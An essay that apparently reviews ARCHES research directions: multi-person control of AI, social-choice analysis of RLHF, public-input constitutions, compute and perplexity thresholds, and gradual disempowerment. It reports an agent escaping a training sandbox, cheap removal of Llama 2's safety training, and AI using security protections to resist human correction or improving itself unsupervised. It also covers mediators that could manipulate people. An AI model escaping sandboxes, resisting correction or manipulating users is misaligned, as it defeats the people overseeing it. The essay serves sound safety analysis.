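Direction 22, by contrast, concerns systems that can predict how a committee would argue. Such a system can fill in details the committee had no time to discuss, but it could also use its predictions to manipulate the members.

For direction 23, Critch and Krueger started from a theorem by Robert Aumann. It implies that two ideally rational people who begin with the same assumptions cannot go on disagreeing about a probability once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows, and so on. Scott Aaronson later showed that they can get within a margin ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits, or around 100 bits for a margin of 0.1. Real committee members rarely begin with the same assumptions, however, and a service that pushed them towards agreement rather than truth could produce groupthink.

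If the members still disagree, the aim of direction 24 is to find a plan that all of them can accept. Critch and Stuart Russell had found in 2017 that when people hold different beliefs, an efficient plan gives more weight over time to whoever's beliefs predict events better. Each person can accept this in advance because each expects their own beliefs to predict best.

The simplest case of direction 25 is a program that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. Two institutes that distrust each other could also agree to give each other some control over how they use a new technology. Cryptographers were already studying how several parties can run a computation jointly, and have continued to do so for their own reasons. AI companies use a modest version internally. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, a technical report from March 2024, mentions two-party controls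 on the company's advanced models.

Most later research on many people directing one AI system concerns crowds rather than committees, whose members know each other and can argue or walk out. The users and paid raters whose preferences shape a chatbot may number in the thousands or millions. They never meet, and they usually don't know how developers will combine their answers.

### How pooled comparisons become a vote

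Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers pool these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts scores into predicted choices. If r(A) is the score of answer A,

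probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Training looks for the scores that best fit the choices raters actually made.

The formula treats disagreement as noise around one shared opinion, but raters may want different things. The reward model has no information about who made which choice, yet it must give each answer a single score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the resulting scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key equation behind this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

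Suppose 55% of raters rank A over B over C, and 45% rank B over C over A. A majority prefers A to B, and the same majority prefers A to C. But the shares of wins add up as follows:

- A gets 0.55 against B and 0.55 against C, for a total of 1.10.
- B gets 0.45 against A and 1.00 against C, for a total of 1.45.
- C gets 0.45 against A and nothing against B, for a total of 0.45.

B wins. The best-fitting scores are about 1.52 for B, 0.99 for A and 0 for C, and they make some poor predictions.

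| Comparison | Actual share | Share predicted from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 55% | 37% |
| A preferred to C | 55% | 73% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The reward model wrongly predicts that most raters prefer B to A. But A's predicted shares, 0.37 and 0.73, still add up to its actual total of 1.10. Even when the best-fitting scores get a particular comparison wrong, each answer's total predicted wins must equal its total actual wins, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit.

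B may well be the better choice, since 45% of raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. As Halpern and colleagues explain, the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, and its critics complain that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

Whether B is better depends on how strongly people feel, which the comparisons don't record. Suppose the larger group values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is then 0.55 for A and about 0.95 for B. If instead the larger group values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, the averages are 0.91 for A and about 0.51 for B. Each group ranks the answers the same way in both cases, so if raters always pick the answer they prefer, the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can reliably recover the order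 of average values from such comparisons alone.

One example is a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users but can seriously harm the few who need the money.

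The result also depends on things that have little to do with what people want. In the example with three answers, A beats B by 55% to 45% if C is removed, even though C was nobody's first choice. If eight paraphrases of A are added instead, and raters like all the versions equally, A's total rises to 5.10 and B's to 5.05, so A wins. Language models routinely produce such paraphrases. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to answers that have many near-duplicates, but somebody then has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as near-duplicates.

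Raters can also gain by lying. If the 55% falsely ranked C above B, B's total would fall to 0.90 and A would win. The winner can also change when developers prepare the data by replacing the raters' choices on each pair with the majority's choice, as many do. According to Halpern and colleagues, this produces another voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats. A beats two and B beats one, so A wins.

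### Other rules and what they give up

Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. Its computational branch was one of the areas Critch's 2020 follow-up post made forecasts about, and it has since become a busy part of alignment research. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites several papers that recommended social choice as a way to think about RLHF, including a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues.

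Social choice theorists often write down conditions that a good rule should meet, called axioms, and check which rules meet them. One of the weakest is unanimity, which requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. The Borda count meets this condition, but Luise Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that reward models can violate it. A real reward model calculates all its scores from features of the answers, so the scores can't be set independently. Suppose everyone prefers answer X to answer Y, and X is longer. If raters prefer the shorter answer in most other comparisons, the model may learn to penalise length so heavily that Y scores higher. Ge and colleagues adapted a voting rule that avoids such failures in a simplified setting. But Kenneth Arrow proved in the mid-twentieth century that, with three or more options, no rule for combining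 rankings can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, so somebody has to choose which condition to drop.

Another approach is to maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this method, MaxMin-RLHF, in 2024, arguing that RLHF may follow a majority group and ignore a minority. Suppose both groups in the example value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. A gives the smaller group nothing and C gives the larger group nothing, so the method picks B. However, a group of 1% can count for as much as the other 99%, even when a small gain for that group means a large loss for everyone else. The result also depends on how researchers divide people into groups.

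Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, kept average satisfaction as the goal and asked how much of it a training method can lose. They defined distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. At β = 5, a person picks the better answer 99% of the time if the two differ in value by 1, and 73% of the time if they differ by 0.2. When each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

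(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

At β = 5 this is about 2.5, so for some populations even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average.

Nash learning from human feedback comes close to this limit when β is large. It looks for a mix of answers that does at least as well as any other mix when raters compare one answer from each, without using scores. Ordinary RLHF has a distortion of at least about β for large β, roughly twice the minimum. Its distortion can be far higher when training has to keep the chatbot close to its original version, as developers normally require. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller.

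Nash learning gives up some consistency and some compromise. If majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, the trained model answers the same question differently at different times. If one answer beats every rival, the model always gives that answer, so in the example it would choose A and leave 45% of raters with their last choice. Asking raters better questions might help more than changing the rule for combining their preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons from each person reveal enough about the different types of people to pursue any chosen measure of welfare.

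All these rules combine preferences into one policy for everybody. Researchers on pluralistic alignment ask whether that is necessary. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as aligning language models to serve diverse preferences at the same time. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three kinds in 2024. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers, so in the example it would explain both A and B. A steerable model adopts whichever perspective the user asks for, so it would give A to one group and B to the other. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the population would, so it would give A 55% of the time and B 45%.

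Each kind has drawbacks. Somebody must decide which views are reasonable enough to include in an Overton answer, and a user who wanted advice may get a survey of views instead. Steerable models can reinforce what people already believe, and they don't help when one decision binds everybody, such as whether a shared system should shut down. A distributional model will sometimes give a person a view that most people reject.

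The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists many new methods from 2026 alone. But according to *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), few papers have trained models to match the spread of human values, although many have measured how far models are from matching it. Some of the field's funding comes from organisations close to the 2020 agendas. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, acknowledges a grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

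### The Habermas Machine

People in a small group can change their minds before anyone counts their preferences. Halpern and colleagues mention AI mediators that could help groups reach shared positions. One is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. They tested it with small groups in the United Kingdom that discussed divisive political questions. Each member wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it using the same steps.

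The 5,734 participants in the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated the machine's as clearer and less biased. Members of a group also tended to hold more similar views afterwards. The same pattern appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly representative of the UK population.

This is probably the closest later work to direction 22, because the system predicts what each member of a group will accept. A lead of 56% to 44% is modest, but a machine can mediate for far more groups than people can. The results are less relevant to direction 23. The mediator looked for common ground among opinions without establishing which were true, so a group could agree on a mistake. Critch and Krueger's warning about manipulation also applies, since a system that predicts which statements people will endorse could favour the ones its owner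 prefers.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) used public input to train a language model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran the project jointly. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a written list of principles such as "choose the response that is least harmful". The researchers wanted to know what would happen if the public wrote the list.

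The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and left out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant suggestions.

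Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns. To score a statement, the researchers multiplied the two groups' estimated probabilities of agreeing with it. This protects smaller groups. If everybody in a group of 900 agrees with a statement and half of a group of 100 does, 95% of people agree overall, but the score is 0.5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score among those statements was 0.723.

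They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the constitutions overlapped, and the public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
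| Helpfulness rating | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating | 0 | 22 |

The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, religion and disability. Only the difference in harmlessness ratings was statistically significant, and it barely was. On a set of political survey questions, the public model's answers resembled those of Americans slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. The researchers think this is because the model declined to give an opinion more often. A representative sample of Americans wrote its constitution, and they may not have wanted a chatbot to share their politics.

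The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It gave weaker evidence that the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers could not directly measure how well a model follows its constitution. They also made many choices themselves, such as writing 21 statements to start the discussion, merging similar ideas by hand, and excluding suggestions that a constitution could not implement, like having the AI report illegal activity.

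### What reached deployed models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made limited use of public input in documents that govern deployed models. Anthropic added one principle from the experiment to Claude 3's constitution, telling the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Most of the other principles were unchanged from May 2023. Anthropic has since written a new constitution, which it treats as the final authority on how Claude should behave. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* reports that outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy helped write it.

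OpenAI had earlier funded a trial, described in *OpenAI x DFT*, that collected the values of 500 Americans. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) dealt more directly with its products. About 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. The two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

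OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes to the Model Spec. It adopted some for the next version and postponed or rejected others. The 80% figure may be too high, because OpenAI had previously trained the reasoning model on data about human preferences. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the proposed changes matched what they had meant.

The same participants also wrote and rated criteria for good answers. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes a full version with around 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no religious commentary, while another wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. The short version contains neither request. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version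 often reflects the dominant views among participants.

In a follow-up study with 982 people, both versions predicted which of two answers a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time. A summary can therefore predict a crowd's preferences fairly well, but its individual members' preferences much less well.

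### Who chooses the rule

Critics object that combining preferences disguises a political decision as a technical one. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that developers often present averaging as democratic although it smooths over legitimate differences between people. The example with three answers supports the critics, because the same opinions produce B if developers pool the raters' choices directly and A if they take majority votes first. An engineer could choose between these methods without noticing that the choice favours one group over another.

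Halpern and colleagues argue that social choice theory makes the values built into a training method explicit, so that people can compare and dispute them. *Relative Principals* also accepts that developers could combine feedback in ways that preserve disagreement or represent minorities. Making the values explicit answers the complaint that the choice is hidden, but the developer still chooses the rule for combining feedback.

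Huang and colleagues offer a different defence, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel. People who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure, and everybody in their experiment had an equal chance to propose statements and vote. That is an advantage over a constitution written by a few employees. But treating participants equally doesn't make the whole procedure fair if the company selects them, frames the questions and decides which results to use.

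Companies have some good reasons to make the final decision themselves. OpenAI points out that its participants judged single answers and may not have considered wider effects, such as mass political manipulation. A majority could also vote for something dangerous. Declining to combine preferences would not be neutral either, because the developer would then decide based on its own preferences.

These replies make a reasonable case for asking the public and publishing the rule. They make a weaker case that the public has a say in what the system does, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants could not overrule the companies. The committee members in direction 25 would have had that power, since each would have controlled part of the system and might have been able to stop it.

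## Many people and many AI systems

Critch and Krueger devoted directions 26 to 29 to the multi/multi case, in which separate people or organisations run AI systems that affect one another. A committee that can stop its own AI system cannot stop a rival's. One party may also need to understand another's system with few chances to inspect it and without invading the owner's privacy.

| Direction | What it asked for | Grade |
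|---|---|---|
| 26. Capacity oversight criteria | Ways to tell which developers have enough resources to need outside oversight | Continued elsewhere |
| 27. Social contract learning | AI systems that respect the mostly unwritten terms on which people and institutions live together | Reframed |
| 28. Reimplementation security | Protection against people altering an AI system in ways that endanger others | Reframed |
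| 29. Human-compatible equilibria | Stable arrangements in which there is little to gain by replacing humans with machines | Reframed |

### Deciding who needs oversight

For direction 26, Critch and Krueger wanted criteria to sort computing activities into four classes: obviously safe, safe if developers take their own precautions, in need of outside regulation, and forbidden. They pointed to American farming rules that apply only above a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage. Rules for AI might use thresholds for data, bandwidth or processing power.

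It is hard to find the right thresholds without building dangerous systems and testing them. Critch and Krueger suggested first measuring how extra speed and memory help a system win games. Researchers could then look for a theory that predicts when one system will dominate another, and eventually what a machine would need to dominate humanity.

Lawmakers set thresholds without waiting for such a theory. They mostly used compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶. A common estimate is

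training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

Regulators can estimate training compute before training begins, but it is a poor guide to a model's ability. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations today could be matched two years later with an eighth as many.

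Critch and Krueger also warned that developers would stay just below any published threshold, as drivers do with speed limits. Something similar happened after October 2022, when American export rules restricted powerful chips whose links to other chips reached 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia then sold China a version of its A100 chip with links of 400 gigabytes per second.

AI companies adopted thresholds based on what a model can do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own frameworks. Under these frameworks, a company strengthens its safeguards when a model gains a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. These thresholds come closer to measuring the danger itself. But the company usually runs the tests and can rewrite the framework, so the thresholds mostly belong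 to the second of the four classes, where developers take their own precautions.

ARCHES has no established link to any of these laws or frameworks. Anthropic modelled its safety levels on those for biological laboratories, and Critch and Krueger had also cited American rules for genetic research. The similarity is weak evidence of influence, because biosafety is an obvious model and size thresholds in regulation are much older than either document. The grade for direction 26 is therefore provisional.

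### The argument over limits on superintelligence

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for directly limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

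Altman and Brockman wanted shared rules so that cautious labs would not fall behind. OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that the pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This is the same problem as at the port, where holding back puts one side at a disadvantage unless the other side also holds back.

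The proposal did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In OpenAI's 2023 essay *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, but admitted that they did not know how to design a mechanism for people to decide democratically on the limits. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the new essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since the ability to monitor models is a real condition, but it is easy to declare that condition met if nobody checks.

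Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower perplexity is better. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss.

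Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure earlier that month and published results for OpenAI's models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast. The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase. One advantage of perplexity over compute is that it reflects improvements in algorithms. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who preferred it to compute alone for this reason.

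Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss in the published data but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

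Labs could also game the measure. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. It also isn't always clear what counts as gaming, since a lab might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens.

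Larsen and colleagues also worry that labs would keep finding better training methods while the limit held, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They support a limit anyway, because it would provide more time and a flawed standard can be improved. Their most troubling point is that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build smarter systems despite the limit. Kaplan mainly wants to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight, and a limit on perplexity alone might not be enough.

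Perplexity also doesn't measure capability relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman want to limit. It can rank models on the same text, but a score isn't enough to tell whether a model could outmanoeuvre a government. Working that out would take something like the theory Critch and Krueger asked for.

### Learning unwritten rules

Critch and Krueger explained direction 27 with an example of a date between Alice, who works for Alphacorp, and Bob, who works for Betacorp. Alice offers to have Alphacorp buy Betacorp's widgets at an exorbitant price. Bob may refuse because he feels Alice is betraying her employer, even though the deal would benefit Betacorp's shareholders and he hasn't read the relevant law. Critch and Krueger wanted AI systems to learn this kind of respect for the social order, including towards people and institutions the systems do not work for.

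They suggested self-driving cars as a place to start. When two such cars meet, each must respect the other vehicle while protecting its own passenger well enough that the passenger remains a customer. The manufacturers must also prevent thousands of cars from causing a traffic jam even when each one drives sensibly.

Later work has mostly concerned language-model agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argued that developers should design agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when their principals order them not to. Laws have the advantage of being written down, and courts can settle disputes about them. But many norms are not laws, so an agent that checked only whether Bob's side of the deal was legal might accept it.

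*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, came closer to the original idea. It argued that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in those roles should help negotiate the standards. The paper makes a philosophical case for something like direction 27 but does not offer a tested method for learning the terms.

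### When one party alters its copy

An arrangement among many AI systems can fail because one party changes its system. Suppose fifty haulage firms book slots at a port through copies of the same agent, which its developer has trained to book with restraint. Any firm could gain by retraining its copy to book more aggressively. The others would then have a reason to do the same, even though nothing was wrong with the original agent.

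For direction 28, Critch and Krueger proposed several defences. Developers could obscure the code of powerful systems so that outsiders can use them without understanding how they work. They could also limit how much of the code their own engineers can read. Someone could also monitor access to hardware powerful enough to reverse-engineer such systems.

These defences are much harder to apply to open-weight models. The developer publishes the model's parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can retrain it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, while keeping its general abilities.

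Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of a model's training data. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, though it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. This approach is less promising for the port, because filtering out every example of selfish behaviour is harder than filtering out a subject such as biological threats.

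Most tests of tampering also check whether a single altered model helps with harmful requests, rather than how it affects a group. Vaid came closer to the original worry by planting one cheater in each network of 256 agents, but was studying how cheating spreads, not how to prevent tampering.

Greater security has drawbacks. Open weights let outsiders study a model, which serves direction 26, and keep a few companies from controlling all the best systems. Critch and Krueger warned that a powerful AI system might use the same protections to stop humans from correcting it.

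### Stable places for humans

Direction 29 is the study of which stable outcomes among humans and AI systems would leave the humans alive and influential. In another of Critch and Krueger's examples, Alice runs a small business and writes a blog to attract clients. Her competitors pay specialists to raise their search rankings, so she pays a firm to design her layout, then to write her headlines, and eventually to write every post. Each step is sensible, but by the end she has no part in her blog. AI systems could replace people in the same way because they are faster or make better decisions. They might also be easier to trust, since a computer, unlike a person, can produce a record of its internal processes.

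Critch and Krueger proposed studying this with program equilibrium, an idea from the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz. Two players each submit a program to play for them, and the programs are in equilibrium if neither player would want to replace their own after seeing the other's. To include a human H, researchers would write a program P that predicts how H behaves when dealing with an AI system Q. If P and Q are in equilibrium, H has some assurance of keeping a place, but only to the extent that P predicts H accurately. This formal version of the problem has attracted little work.

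Critch and Krueger mentioned one trivial solution, a game that rewards only players who can show they are human. Elections already work roughly like this, since only people can vote. But a vote is worth less if the government no longer needs the voters for anything else.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In 2021 Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells stories of human extinction that no single person or machine causes. In one, companies adopt AI tools for management and gradually automate everything else. The most automated companies trade fastest, and together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. By the time people realise that the web is using up resources they need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, they depend on it too much to shut it down.

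A robust agent-agnostic process continues much the same whichever agents carry it out. If one company in the web refuses to automate, another takes its place. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who had contributed to the concept, commented on the essay as tkgilbert. He recommended looking at the structure of the market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, rather than particular firms.

Even a modest growth advantage can be enough for fully automated firms to make up most of an economy. Suppose half of an economy automates fully and grows by 10% a year, while the other half keeps its human managers and grows by 5%. After 30 years, the human-managed firms' share will have fallen from 50% to about 20%, without anyone forcing them to close.

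*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, turns this kind of story into a general argument. David Krueger was one of the co-authors, which makes it a rare case of an author of ARCHES returning to one of its multi/multi questions. The argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
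2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Failures in one system worsen the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
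6. People could eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

The second step adds the most to Critch's essay because it explains why institutions have served people until now. A government that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars has to keep them reasonably content. Some political scientists argue that many oil-rich states are unresponsive to their citizens because they can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes. *Gradual Disempowerment* also extends the argument beyond companies to states and culture, and it doesn't require the outcome to be extinction.

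The main objection is that people with loyal AI systems would foresee the danger and act to prevent it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, pressed Critch on a similar point in 2021, asking how a firm with well-aligned AI would end up working against its own shareholders.

The objection is strongest for shareholders. It is weaker for people who live on their wages, because an honest AI adviser can warn them that employers no longer need them but can't restore their bargaining power. Advice also doesn't change the fact that any firm or country may lose by slowing down alone. If the owners of AI systems stay in control, the result is extreme inequality among humans rather than the disempowerment of humanity. The sixth step requires the owners to lose control too. Competition is the best reason to expect this, since owners who spend their profits on human purposes will grow more slowly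 than those who reinvest everything in machines. Governments have restrained competition before, for instance by banning child labour, but they did so while they still needed their citizens.

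## Understanding other agents

Understanding is the first of the four capabilities in the Cooperative AI agenda. It covers predicting how other agents will behave and knowing the preferences and beliefs behind their behaviour. Dafoe and colleagues also included understanding without explicit reasoning, such as that of a sports team that has practised until its passes are automatic.

Sometimes understanding another agent is enough to make cooperation possible. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher wants to work on problem C, ideally with a colleague. The colleague would enjoy C or D equally, but only if the two work together. The colleague will choose C if they know the first researcher prefers it, but otherwise may choose D, leaving both to work alone.

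Beliefs about beliefs matter too. A driver at a junction wants to know whether the other driver has seen her, and whether he knows that she has seen him. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. More of this ability can sometimes make cooperation harder. Suppose the two haulage firms know they will share the port for exactly ten weeks. Neither has a reason to hold back in week ten, because the other can't retaliate later. If both know this, neither has a reason to hold back in week nine, and so on back to week one. This reasoning requires about as many layers of "each knows that the other knows" as there are weeks, so cooperation can survive if the firms' mutual knowledge has fewer layers.

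| Problem | What it involves | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Learning what another agent wants | Continued elsewhere |
| Beliefs | Working out what another agent thinks, including about oneself | Reframed |
| Zero-shot coordination | Working with a partner one never trained with | Sustained |
| Opponent shaping | Influencing how another agent learns | Sustained |

Alignment researchers did most of the work on preferences, for their own reasons. Jakob Foerster and his collaborators did much of the work on zero-shot coordination and opponent shaping, and had started on both before the Cooperative AI agenda appeared.

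### Private conventions

Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. This works well in chess, where a strange strategy may even be an advantage. But in a cooperative game, the copies can settle on conventions that an unfamiliar partner would not understand.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrated this with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, because they learn through practice which one to pull. If separately trained agents do this and are then paired, they will match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would earn much more by pulling the 0.9 lever, which strangers can both single out because it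 is the only one with a different payoff.

Their method, other-play, relabels the interchangeable parts of a game at random during training, and does so differently for each player. An agent then can't rely on "the third lever from the left", because its partner's third lever is a different one. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, J is their expected score and φ is a random relabelling, training maximises

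average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂)).

Hu and colleagues tested their method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or rank. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a private convention in which the hint "blue" means "play your leftmost card". Hu and colleagues prevented such codes by shuffling the colours. They also trained some of their agents to predict whether cards were playable.

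| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with a separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. But the designers had to specify which features were interchangeable, and the method did not eliminate every private code. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a code that shuffling the colours could not disrupt.

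Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. Hu and colleagues tried this in Hanabi by training a population of agents, without success. The approach worked better in Overcooked, a video game about sharing a kitchen. In 2021 DJ Strouse and colleagues, two of whom had co-written the Cooperative AI agenda, trained an agent with a pool of self-play agents and earlier, less skilled versions of them. It scored higher with human players than self-play agents did, even though it was trained without human data. Unfamiliar partners later became a standard part of test suites such as Melting Pot.

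### Strangers who share a language

Language models learn from human writing, so models from different companies start with many of the same conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar et al., 2026) tested 17 models on Hanabi. When two different models played together, their score reliably fell between the scores each got with copies of itself. Scores did not collapse as they had in the earlier drop from 24 to 2.5. Language models seem to have solved this part of the problem incidentally, though they played less well than the specialised agents. The best of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced humans.

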